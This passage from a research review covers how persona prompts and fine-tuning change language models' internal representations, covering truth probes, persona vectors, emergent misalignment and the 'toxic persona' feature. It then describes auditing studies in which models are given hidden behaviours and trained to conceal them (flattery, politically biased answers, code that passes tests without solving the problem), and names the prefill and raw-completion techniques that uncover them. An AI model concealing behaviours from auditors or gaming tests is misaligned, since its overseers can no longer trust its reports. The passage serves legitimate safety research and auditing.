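Lampinen and colleagues made the margin negative with a simple prompt. They told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. On new science questions, the wrong answers then scored higher than the correct ones. The prompt presumably left the model's knowledge of science intact. The probe may have been tracking which answer the context called for, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day examples included, to find a direction that still separated true answers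 from false ones under this prompt.

They then used this sturdier probe during longer role-plays. In one conversation the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it starts with the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general facts but became negative for questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" The same happened when another model had written the whole script and Gemma only processed it. Putting a science-fiction story in the context, clearly framed as fiction, had a much weaker effect.

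The topic of the questions can't fully explain why this result differs from the one for historical characters, since the ether is relevant to Darwin too. Two other differences could explain it. Lampinen and colleagues took their readout from the model's answer instead of a user's statement, and their conversations already contained several replies in character, whereas a system prompt describes a character who has not spoken yet. Applying their readout to the historical characters, using the answer "Yes" to a question about the ether, would show which difference matters.

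A flipped probe reading is also compatible with role-play. A model that plays a god needs some internal state that marks "Yes, I am divine" as the right thing to say. The role-play interpretation requires only that the model also represents the facts, perhaps along another direction. Researchers could look for this representation by training a probe on both ordinary conversations and role-plays, with answers labelled by what is actually true. Lampinen and colleagues took a first step by including opposite day in the training data, but the resulting probe failed on role-plays outside that data.

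### Preferences change more easily than facts

Unlike truth, a model's preferences have no standard outside the model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for how much a model prefers a task, trained on the default assistant. It was tested on 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. The harmful tasks scored lower than the harmless ones for the assistant, but 1.15 higher under an evil persona prompt.

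Because a probe can pick up such a difference from the text alone, the study also trained a similar probe on a separate model's text embeddings of the same conversations. The difference between this probe's scores for harmful and harmless tasks shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 under the evil persona but stayed negative. Some of the shift is predictable from the prompt, but the reversal appeared only in the hidden states of the model playing the character.

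This is better evidence for the representation reading than the study of historical characters offers, because the persona changed what a probe decodes about the same tasks. The result can still be described as role-play, with the model representing what its character wants, but the model may have no preference apart from the character's. A model can still represent that the ether doesn't exist while it plays Darwin, whereas it is unclear what it would mean for a model playing an evil character to "really" prefer harmless tasks, unless another direction still carries the assistant's preferences and affects what the model does.

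### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Researchers also study how models represent the persona itself. Beckmann and Butlin describe how Chen and colleagues computed persona vectors in 2025. They prompted a model to show a trait, such as flattering the user, and to suppress it, then applied the averaging method for steering vectors. They could use the vectors to strengthen or weaken the trait and to predict how a model's personality would shift after narrow fine-tuning. This is evidence of a causal role, although other vectors might have the same effect on behaviour.

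Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They gave three open-weight models 275 roles, from "reviewer" to "ghost". Each role had five system prompts and 240 questions, which makes 1,200 replies. They discarded the replies that did not express the role, and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of the rest. The axis is then

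Assistant Axis = average for the default assistant − average of the role vectors

The roles differed most along a direction close to this axis. Roles like consultant and reviewer were at one end, and ghosts, bards and hermits were at the other. The default assistant was almost at one end of the range. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles, depending on the model.

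Steering away from the assistant's end made the models more likely to take on a role completely. Lu and colleagues tested this with 50 roles near that end, including lawyer and researcher. Without steering, a model given the lawyer role typically offered legal help but still called itself a language model. "Experienced physician" is probably also near the assistant's end, so a physician prompt may leave the model much closer to its default character than a ghost or Victorian naturalist prompt would.

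A model can also drift along the axis without any persona prompt. Coding and practical questions kept the models near the assistant end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. Limiting how far the hidden states could move along the axis reduced harmful and bizarre replies without reducing the models' abilities. Because of this drift, an investigator who compares personas over long conversations may find that the default assistant has changed too.

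These vectors do not show whether a persona changes the representation of anything else. Since Lu and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the replies, the vector for "ghost" partly reflects the words the model uses when playing a ghost. When they ran the same transcripts through the version of Gemma 2 27B that had not been post-trained, they found nearly the same main directions. They take this as a sign that the directions come from pre-training. The result would also fit a simpler explanation, that the directions describe the kind of text the model is processing. In ordinary chat replies, the directions that distinguish roles account for 19% to 34% of the variation in hidden states, and much of the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

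### Where persona information enters

Activation patching can trace how a persona prompt affects an answer. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, gave small models multiple-choice questions under prompts that differed in one word, such as "good student" and "bad student". They picked questions that the model got right under the first prompt and wrong under the second. They then repeated the second run, replaced the output of one component with its output from the first run, and measured how much this helped the correct answer:

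effect = change in the logit of the correct answer − average change over the four options

If the correct logit rises by 0.5 and the average by 0.2, the effect is 0.3. Patching had the largest effects in early feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and in middle attention layers, which move information between tokens. In the first feed-forward layer, patching only the persona word worked nearly as well as patching every token. Poonia and Jain suggest that the early layers build the meaning of the persona word and the middle layers carry it to the answer.

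The early effect is partly a result of the design. The two prompts differ only in the persona word, so the runs start out differing only at that position. The questions were also chosen so that the patch comes from a run that got the answer right, which guarantees some improvement. This makes it hard to accept the paper's further claim that patching from a neutral prompt improves answers by removing bias. The personas also had a tiny overall effect, with negative descriptions lowering the probability of the correct answer by 0.0027 compared with positive ones in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

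Studies using other methods have pointed to different layers. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave three 32-layer models statements that express a personality, an ethical theory or a political view. The hidden states for statements that fitted a given personality, theory or view were clearly separate from those for statements that didn't only in the last third of the layers. The ethical theories shared many of their most distinctive activations, while the political views had more of their own. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for sparse features that change a model's personality when used for steering. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they selected features in layers 6 to 13. These features still responded to the same traits after the text was thoroughly reworded.

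The results are compatible because each method measures something different. Patching shows where the persona word starts to matter, steering shows where a change still affects later computation, and separation shows where the differences between personas are largest. Late layers are close to the choice of the next word, so a difference that appears only there fits the interpretation that the persona changes the model's wording. Cintas and colleagues did not give the models persona prompts, so their findings concern how a model represents other people's views, not how it behaves when it adopts them.

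### The persona selection model

In 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed the persona selection model as a general account of these findings. As Beckmann and Butlin summarise it, a language model learns during pre-training to simulate many kinds of characters, because this helps it predict what people write. It infers from the context which character is speaking and continues as that character would. Post-training makes the helpful assistant the most likely character but doesn't remove the others.

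On this account, a persona prompt selects a character that the model could already play. This fits the finding that playing a historical character leaves a model's factual knowledge in place, since the model needs that knowledge for all its other characters. The account also explains emergent misalignment. Insecure code or bad medical advice is more typical of a malicious character than of a competent assistant, so training on either makes the malicious character more likely everywhere.

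Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found that fine-tuning changes the other characters a model can play, not only which character is most likely. They had four models answer a questionnaire about morality as 100 different personas, before and after fine-tuning on insecure code. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. Repeated answers by the same persona also became less consistent in every model.

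Harmless fine-tuning caused much of this damage too. After training on secure code, 48% of GPT-4o's answers were at the ends of the scale. But the harmful data did more harm in all four models, and the models still did about as well on a test of general knowledge. Inside a large Qwen model, the hidden states for 1,000 persona prompts varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code. Costa and Vicente measured this with the participation ratio,

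PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. With equal variance along four directions the ratio is 4, and with all the variance along one direction it is 1. They see the loss of variety as an addition to the persona selection model, since training could both favour a darker character and blur the differences between characters.

Sturgeon and colleagues raise a second possible difficulty, suggesting that role-play selects a character while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's view of the world. Their evidence is that misalignment rotates the truth direction. At layer 56 of Llama, the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.58. But it was 0.82 after persona fine-tuning and 0.40 after character training, which is an even larger rotation, so rotation doesn't distinguish misalignment from playing a character. A more informative test would be to give the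 original model an evil persona prompt and check whether the same false statements gain the same lift. If prompting and harmful fine-tuning produced the same behaviour through clearly different internal changes, selecting an existing character could not be the full explanation.

A goal that the model pursued under every persona, and that investigators could trace to the same internal state each time, would be stronger evidence against the account. It would contradict the account's strong form, in which the model has no aims apart from those of the character it is playing.

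### Facts, values and "risk"

For well-established facts under a persona prompt, the role-play reading has the best support. Llama answered fully in character while measurements of truth inside the model hardly changed, and models fine-tuned on the characters retracted most of their false claims when challenged. The wording reading is too weak for these cases because the characters make different claims rather than rephrasing the same ones. For claims about the speaker, such as whether it is conscious, a long role-play can reverse what a probe decodes. This favours the representation reading in its weakest sense, that the decodable information changed, unless another probe still finds the original facts. The representation reading has stronger support for preferences, because the reversal went beyond what the text alone could explain.

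"Risk" combines a fact with a value. How often an operation leads to complications is factual, and a physician persona will probably leave the model's representation of it alone. Whether a given rate is acceptable is closer to a preference, and a persona might well change how the model represents that. The physician study tested which words are close to "risk" rather than either of these judgements. Closeness between words is a matter of geometry, which truth and preference probes don't measure. A follow-up could extract the hidden states of the 200 words from Llama under both personas and compare the cosines, with the same paraphrases and controls as for the choices. If the choices changed and the cosines didn't, that would be evidence for role-play, at least in Llama.

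## Carrying findings from open-weight models to a closed one

Suppose the follow-up finds that the physician persona changes Llama's word choices but not its cosines. To apply this finding to the closed model, the investigators have to treat Llama as a surrogate, an open-weight model studied in place of the closed one, and assume that the persona has the same effect inside both. Research on similarities between language models gives this assumption some support. Investigators can also measure how well a result carries over to an open model they held out, and developers sometimes publish studies of their own closed models.

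### Shared geometry

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It argues that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways. If language models converge like this, an outsider can estimate a closed model's geometry by averaging the geometries of open ones. The cross-model consensus is one such estimate, and it correlated at 0.74 with the geometry of the model left out.

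Much of the evidence uses a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its simplest form, CKA makes a table of the dot products between items for each model, turns each table into a list, and computes the cosine between the two lists. The tables include every item's dot product with itself, which is always large, so even unrelated tables look alike. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors with d numbers each, CKA is about d / (d + n). With 1,024 items and 4,096 numbers per vector, that is 0.80. CKA can therefore be higher for wider models even when they have nothing in common.

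Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling which items belong together and counting only the similarity above what shuffled data produce. They also corrected for the habit of reporting the best-matching pair of layers, which favours deep models because they have more pairs to choose from. Across 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model, compared on 1,024 images with text, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbours kept its correlation of about 0.85. They conclude that capable models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

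Every pair in that test included a vision model, so language models may still have a lot in common with one another. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 language models from five families, using a version of CKA that removes the bias. They represented each word t by the direction at layer ℓ that most increases the model's tendency to produce it:

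v_t = J_ℓᵀ u_t

where u_t is the word's unembedding and J_ℓ is the average effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the final layer. For 1,456 words, the CKA between models from different families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the last, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. The similarity stopped growing at about a billion parameters. This is compatible with the results for vision models, because models can share much of their geometry without becoming more alike as they grow.

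Murphy and Brostow also fitted a rotation between pairs of models on 6,000 words and used it to carry the vectors of 300 other words from one model to the other. The rotated vectors had 92% of the steering effect of vectors carried over by the best linear map. A rotation preserves cosines, whereas a general linear map can change them by stretching the space, as in the toy model with the surgery and lottery sentences. Trained models apparently differ little by such stretching, at least for common words. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that a single rotation also carried facts, such as a country's capital, between models trained separately on English and on other languages.

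Results for reasoning problems are less encouraging. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems to 14 models and read the hidden state at the end of each problem. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be right. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Untrained networks were more similar to one another (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), which Usama and Chang take as a sign that much of the similarity comes from architecture rather than learning.

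The high scores are hard to interpret because they come from plain CKA, which is biased upward here. With 800 problems and a vector of 4,096 numbers for each, unrelated random vectors would score about 0.84, though the baseline for real hidden states is probably lower because they vary along fewer directions. The overlap between nearest neighbours is better evidence of similarity. On the 201 hardest problems, two models shared about 65% of each problem's five nearest neighbours, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The low CKA scores in the later layers are also informative, because the bias can only raise a score.

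Word meanings may be an easier case than reasoning. Murphy and Brostow found good agreement on words even in late layers. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a measured representation depends on the input data as well as the model. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement about convergence to some researchers using stricter criteria for alignment than others. For the physician study, an open model probably shows which words are nearest to "risk" in a closed model more reliably than it shows how near they are.

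Steering vectors also transfer unevenly between models. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reports that vectors translated into Llama by a rotation scored only 5.6 points lower for faithfulness than vectors computed in Llama itself. But in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), vectors for the language of a reply worked well for some languages and poorly for others when moved from a small Gemma model to a larger one. As *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains, a transfer tests what a direction does in the second model. Success therefore doesn't prove that the two representations are identical. Outsiders can't fit a map for transferring vectors into a closed model, because they would need its hidden states or weights.

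A persona study must also assume that models respond to the persona in similar ways. If a model's similarity table under a persona correlates at 0.95 with its default table, the default leaves about 10% of the variance unexplained (1 − 0.95²). The consensus leaves about 45% of the variance in a new model unexplained (1 − 0.74²), so the differences between models are much larger than the effect of the persona. Even two models with similar default geometries could respond to the persona in opposite ways.

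### Calibrating on several open models

Investigators can measure how behaviour relates to hidden states in several open models and test whether the relationship holds in another open model, rather than assume that models are alike. For the physician study, they would give each open model the same 200 words under both personas and compute two numbers, b for the change in its choices and h for the change in its hidden-state cosines. Each number is 1 minus the noise-corrected correlation between the two personas' tables.

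Next they would fit a line that predicts h from b using every model except one, predict h for the model they left out, and repeat this for each model. If the predictions were good, they could estimate the closed model's h from its b, with a margin of error based on the errors in those predictions.

Schiekiera and colleagues did not run this test. Their regression explained up to 84% of the variance on new words for Llama-3.1-8B, but it had been trained on that model's hidden states. Outsiders can't get hidden states from a closed model, so they would need the regression to work on a model it wasn't trained on, and its success with new words doesn't show how well it would do that.

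For that purpose, their sample size is eight, because they tested eight models. Suppose that the correlation between choices and hidden states averages 0.43 across the eight and that its standard deviation between models is 0.08. (The second figure is invented.) If the values are roughly normally distributed, the 95% prediction interval for another model of the same kind is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/m)

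where s is the standard deviation, m is the number of models and t is 2.36 for eight models. The interval runs from 0.23 to 0.63, so the choices could be a poor guide to the next model's hidden states or a fairly good one.

With over a million trials per model, each model's correlation is already very precise. More trials would hardly narrow the interval, because its width comes from the differences between models. The table shows how the interval would change with more models if the standard deviation stayed the same.

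| Models tested | 95% prediction interval | Chance that the next model falls outside the range seen so far |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±0.28 | 40% |
| 8 | ±0.20 | 22% |
| 16 | ±0.18 | 12% |
| 32 | ±0.17 | 6% |

The last column needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the next model is a random draw from the same population, it is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 models, so it comes first or last with probability 2 / (m + 1).

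Adding more models cannot narrow the interval below about ±0.16 unless the investigators can explain why the models differ. The table also understates the value of a larger sample, because eight models give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the observed value from eight models is 0.08, the true one could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.16.

A closed flagship model is also not a random draw from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The investigators could fit a trend with the logarithm of size and extend it to, say, a trillion parameters. But with these eight models and the same scatter of 0.08 around the trend, the prediction interval would be about ±1.4. Correlations only run from −1 to 1, so the investigators could infer practically nothing about the large model from these eight.

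The remedy is to test more models, especially large ones. Studdiford and colleagues collected triplet judgments from 77 open-weight models, so the behavioural part is feasible. Related models provide less evidence than independent ones. Two of the eight models that Schiekiera and colleagues studied, for example, come from Mistral and may share training data. Investigators should therefore leave out a whole family at a time, or the test will be easier than applying the findings to the closed model.

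### What developers have found inside closed models

Unlike outsiders, OpenAI's researchers can read GPT-4o's hidden states. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this access to find out what causes emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice in one of eight subjects, such as health or car maintenance. They asked each version 44 unrelated questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world, and another model graded the answers for malicious or unethical content.

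To see what had changed inside the model, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning, then steered the original model with each one. Ten features stood out because strengthening any one of them made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

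The most powerful of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. The rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned versions from the others, but Wang and colleagues had ranked the features partly by how much their activity rose in nine of these same versions. Better evidence of its usefulness is that its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was wrong, while the misalignment score was still zero.

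This is direct evidence from a closed model for the persona selection account, on which harmful training makes an existing bad character more likely. The feature also responded strongly to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that tell the model to adopt a persona. So prompting and fine-tuning can activate the same feature. Strengthening the feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, which suggests that a persona can change a model's behaviour without changing its factual knowledge. But Wang and colleagues judged that knowledge from the model's answers, and did not measure whether the feature altered the representation of any other concept.

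Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, a grader could spot it, and the fine-tuning was brief. A physician persona is likely to produce a subtler change, with no obvious score to guide the search.

Anthropic has studied Claude in a similar way, as in Lindsey's experiments with injected concepts. Murphy and Brostow describe another example, the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in work on Claude models. The lens, which assigns each word the direction v_t, identifies an output-facing "workspace", an internal stage from which later layers produce the output. Anthropic could use it to compare the angle between the directions for "risk" and "complication" in conversations with and without a physician persona. That would come close to answering the physician study's question for Claude, though only for the part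 of the representation that affects the output.

Outsiders can repeat the methods on open-weight models, but they can't repeat the measurements on the closed ones. Murphy and Brostow applied the Jacobian lens to 45 open-weight models. Wang and colleagues cite other researchers who produced emergent misalignment in open models with as few as 14 billion parameters. Those models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and remained coherent 99% of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o itself, and the fine-tuning service they would need to repeat the behavioural experiments is closing.

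### Concepts extracted from several models

According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, a study published in *Science* in 2026 used one method to look for 512 concepts across open models. The concepts were of five kinds: fears, moods, places, experts such as a medievalist, and personas such as Ada Lovelace. For a concept like "conspiracy theorist", the researchers recorded hidden states for 100 prompts related to it and 100 unrelated ones. They trained an algorithm to tell the two sets apart and used the pattern it found to strengthen or weaken the concept in the model's replies.

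Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, an early version of the work, give the details. At each layer, they train a predictor f that estimates from a hidden state x whether the concept is present. The predictor can be non-linear, so they find its most important direction by averaging over the n training prompts:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) points in the direction in which the prediction changes fastest at xᵢ. The top eigenvector of M is the direction in which the prediction changes most overall. The steering method uses this vector, with a separate one for each layer.

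Detectors built from directions like these used Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states to identify hallucinated answers in one benchmark with 93.8% accuracy. When asked to judge the same answers, Llama was right only 60.0% of the time and GPT-4o 65.2%. The detectors had an advantage because they were trained on examples from the benchmark. Still, a model's hidden states can contain information that a direct question doesn't bring out.

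The *Science* study is better evidence that its method transfers between models than that its findings do. The researchers trained a new predictor for every model, so success in several models doesn't show that "Ada Lovelace" has the same relation to other concepts in each. According to UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements*, the researchers expect the method to work on any open-source model but could not test closed models such as Claude.

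Steering also may not reproduce the effect of a persona prompt. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting cannot. A physician vector could therefore put a model into a state that no physician prompt produces. Investigators studying the prompt should measure the hidden states with the prompt in place, and use steering only to test whether a change they find affects the model's choices.

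### Where transfer breaks

Size affects behaviour more than it seems to affect geometry. Murphy and Brostow's models had similar geometries above about a billion parameters, but the smallest models in Linhardt and colleagues' triplet study answered at chance even though their hidden states contained the relevant similarities. Calibrating on very small models could therefore underestimate how well a large model's choices reflect its hidden states. Larger models may also respond more to internal changes, since the *Science* researchers found newer and larger models easier to steer.

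Post-training is another source of differences. Murphy and Brostow tested base models, which have had no post-training, whereas a closed model is a trained assistant. Wang and colleagues found that when they rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving bad advice, a version without safety training became much more misaligned than the safety-trained version. Safety training made little difference when they used ordinary fine-tuning to train GPT-4o on bad advice. A surrogate may therefore match a closed model under one kind of training or prompting but not under another.

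The broadest features of personas transfer best between models. Lu and colleagues correlated the positions of roles along the main directions of variation in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Correlations between all three models were above 0.92 for the first direction, which is close to the Assistant Axis. For the second, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but below 0.61 with Gemma. For the third, Qwen and Llama correlated at only 0.56, and Gemma's direction was almost unrelated to theirs. An open model could therefore be a good guide to how far a closed model's physician persona is from its default assistant, but a poor guide to what distinguishes that persona from a lawyer.

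The default assistants also differed. Gemma's was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, Qwen's to pensive and educational, and Llama's to strategic and diplomatic. Since a persona effect is a difference from the default, the same physician persona could produce a large effect in one model and a small one in another.

Some models also resist roles that others accept. Lu and colleagues sorted replies by whether the model took on a role fully or only in part while still calling itself an AI. They kept each combination of role and degree that had at least ten replies, which left between 377 and 463 of a possible 550, depending on the model. If the open-weight surrogate plays a physician and the closed model only offers medical help as an AI, the investigators are comparing two different conditions.

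Hidden reasoning gives a persona another way to affect the answer. Wang and colleagues could read o3-mini's reasoning, in which the original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT. After they rewarded it for bad advice, the model sometimes adopted a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning instead. A surrogate that answers immediately lacks this route. A physician persona might leave the representation of "risk" in the surrogate's hidden states unchanged, but still change the closed model's answer because that model first writes several paragraphs as a physician.

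### Choosing a surrogate

The investigators can check most of these points before they look at any hidden states.

- Use the strongest open-weight chat model they can run, plus a smaller model from the same family to see whether the effect changes with size.
- Include models from at least three developers, and keep one family back for the final test.
- If the closed model reasons before it answers, choose a surrogate that does so too, and read its reasoning for signs of role-play.
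- Compare the default assistants first. Their forced-choice tables should agree almost as well as the noise allows.
- Give both models the behavioural check on the persona, and drop any surrogate that adopts the role much more or less fully than the closed model.
- Compare the persona effects word by word. If "complication" moves towards "risk" in the closed model, it should do so in the surrogate.
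- Decide in advance how much disagreement would rule a surrogate out.

A surrogate that passes every check can still differ internally from the closed model, since different representations can produce the same choices. The case is stronger if several surrogates behave like the closed model and show the same internal change. If they behave alike but differ internally, the behaviour evidently doesn't determine what happens inside, and investigators should not draw a conclusion about the closed model from any one of them.

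The best open-weight models of autumn 2026 still trail the best closed models on general capability tests, but they come much closer than the models used in most of this research. The largest language model Murphy and Brostow studied has 32 billion parameters. Usama and Chang ran most of their models on a single consumer graphics card and needed two data-centre processors for the largest, which had 70 and 72 billion parameters. Researchers with more computing power could close much of the gap between surrogate and target by repeating these measurements on the strongest open-weight models.

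## Testing black-box methods on models with known hidden properties

Even a good surrogate can't confirm a conclusion about a closed model, because outsiders never see the right answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing methods on a model whose hidden property they chose themselves. They train an open-weight model to have a property that direct questions don't reveal, give it to investigators who don't know what the property is, and count how often the investigators find it. If some investigators get only a chat interface and others also get hidden states, the counts show how much each kind of access helps.

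### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B by planting 14 behaviours, each in four models. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in most replies. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, some models give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and others favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

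The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a third model judged that at least one of the ten was right. Each tool got 16 runs on each of the 56 models, for a total of 896.

In every run, the investigator could write system prompts and hold conversations, which is roughly what most commercial interfaces allow. The table shows the investigator's success with this access alone and with some of the 12 tools that Sheshadri and colleagues added.

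| Tool | Access it needs | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | Messages and system prompts | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | Input without chat formatting | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Control of the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer the investigator began, with a helper model | Control of the model's turn | 51.6% |
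| The same three tools without a helper model | As above | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Hidden states | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, since they use only text. But they all need control over how the interface formats a conversation, which closed services may not allow. Claude's newest models, for example, don't let the user write the start of the model's answer. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, the relevant figure is closer to 35.5% than to 58.0%.

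Outsiders may still be able to get some of the advantage. Without a helper model, the three tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator made little use of them. It never used raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time for the tools, success rose by about 17 to 23 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test ordinary chat with such a helper, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the special access rather than from trying many different inputs. For someone studying a closed model, that test is the most useful comparison missing from the benchmark.

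Petri's results show how much depends on the choice of questions. Its standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. With Petri's transcripts, the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat, but identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 for ordinary chat. Investigators who had read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of them based those questions on ideas from the summaries.

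Other tools found good evidence that the investigator failed to use. For example, one target model wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Low success with a tool therefore doesn't prove that the hidden states lacked the information.

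### How the training changed the results

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 documents describing a fictional model called PRISM-4 that had the behaviour, then told it in the system prompt that it was PRISM-4. They also used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour. In the simpler one, they trained the models on replies that didn't reveal it. In the stronger one, KTO, they also trained the models against replies that had revealed it.

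Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the simpler concealment, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with KTO. Raw text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0% and all four groups are the same size, so it averaged about 31% on the models trained on conversations. When given raw text to continue, a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 may write more of them, and the investigator can find the answer in that text. This reveals what the model was trained on, which in these models happens to be a description of the behaviour.

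White-box tools helped in only one of the four groups. On document-trained models with the simpler concealment, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same concealment, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models trained to conceal with KTO. Gains from tools could be much larger on individual models. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, investigators succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 15 with two of the black-box tools. However, this was one of 12 models on which Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools.

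A model built to have a hidden behaviour may not show it reliably. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models under criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its replies to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven did. An investigator who fails to find a behaviour may have missed it because it rarely appears, not because the method is bad.

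Training the models to report on themselves has helped only a little so far. *WaXup* (2026) tried this on AuditBench's Qwen3-14B models. With the best version of the training, the models named their hidden behaviour 4.7 percentage points more often than the baseline, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% of self-reports to about 20%.

### Secret words and activation oracles

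*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test, in which the researchers planted facts instead of tendencies. One family of models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, and a third acted on knowledge of the user's gender but denied having it. The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. For example, they asked a model with a secret word to give hints about any word it liked, to see whether it would choose the secret one.

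The auditor was a small language model that knew what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess for a word or a gender and five for an instruction. Writing the start of the tested model's answer, or making that model write the user's side of the conversation, gave success rates above 90% for the instructions and for gender. Neither method worked well for the secret words. White-box tools gave smaller but fairly consistent gains. Long prompts full of examples of an assistant revealing secrets require only an ordinary interface, but they were largely ineffective. As in AuditBench, the best black-box methods needed control over the format of the conversation.

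According to Cywiński and colleagues, the hidden states were less useful than one might expect because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret. The secret may therefore be absent from the hidden states at that moment. The same could happen in a persona study, so investigators who want to know how a physician persona affects "risk" should read the hidden states while the model is doing a task that requires the concept.

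A newer white-box tool did better on the same models. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training used about a million examples, including questions about system prompts and predicting the words around an activation. None of the activations came from a model with a planted secret. The oracles still identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool, and the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. They also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret.

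An oracle could succeed by reconstructing the prompt from the activations, as other verbalisers sometimes do. To test this, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models on invented biographies and then gave them only a person's name. The oracles correctly named details such as the person's favourite food or sport about 14% of the time in open-weight models, compared with 5% without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model that Anthropic's own researchers could inspect, they were right 35% of the time. The answers were not in the prompt, so the activations must have contained some of this information.

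Oracles guess even when the activations contain little useful information. Torrielli (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that an oracle's stated confidence was useless. Having the oracle score each of a preset list of possible answers gave the best confidence estimates. On one task in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle needed activations from about 20 tokens to match a text-only method and outperformed it with 50.

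### The same behaviour with different insides

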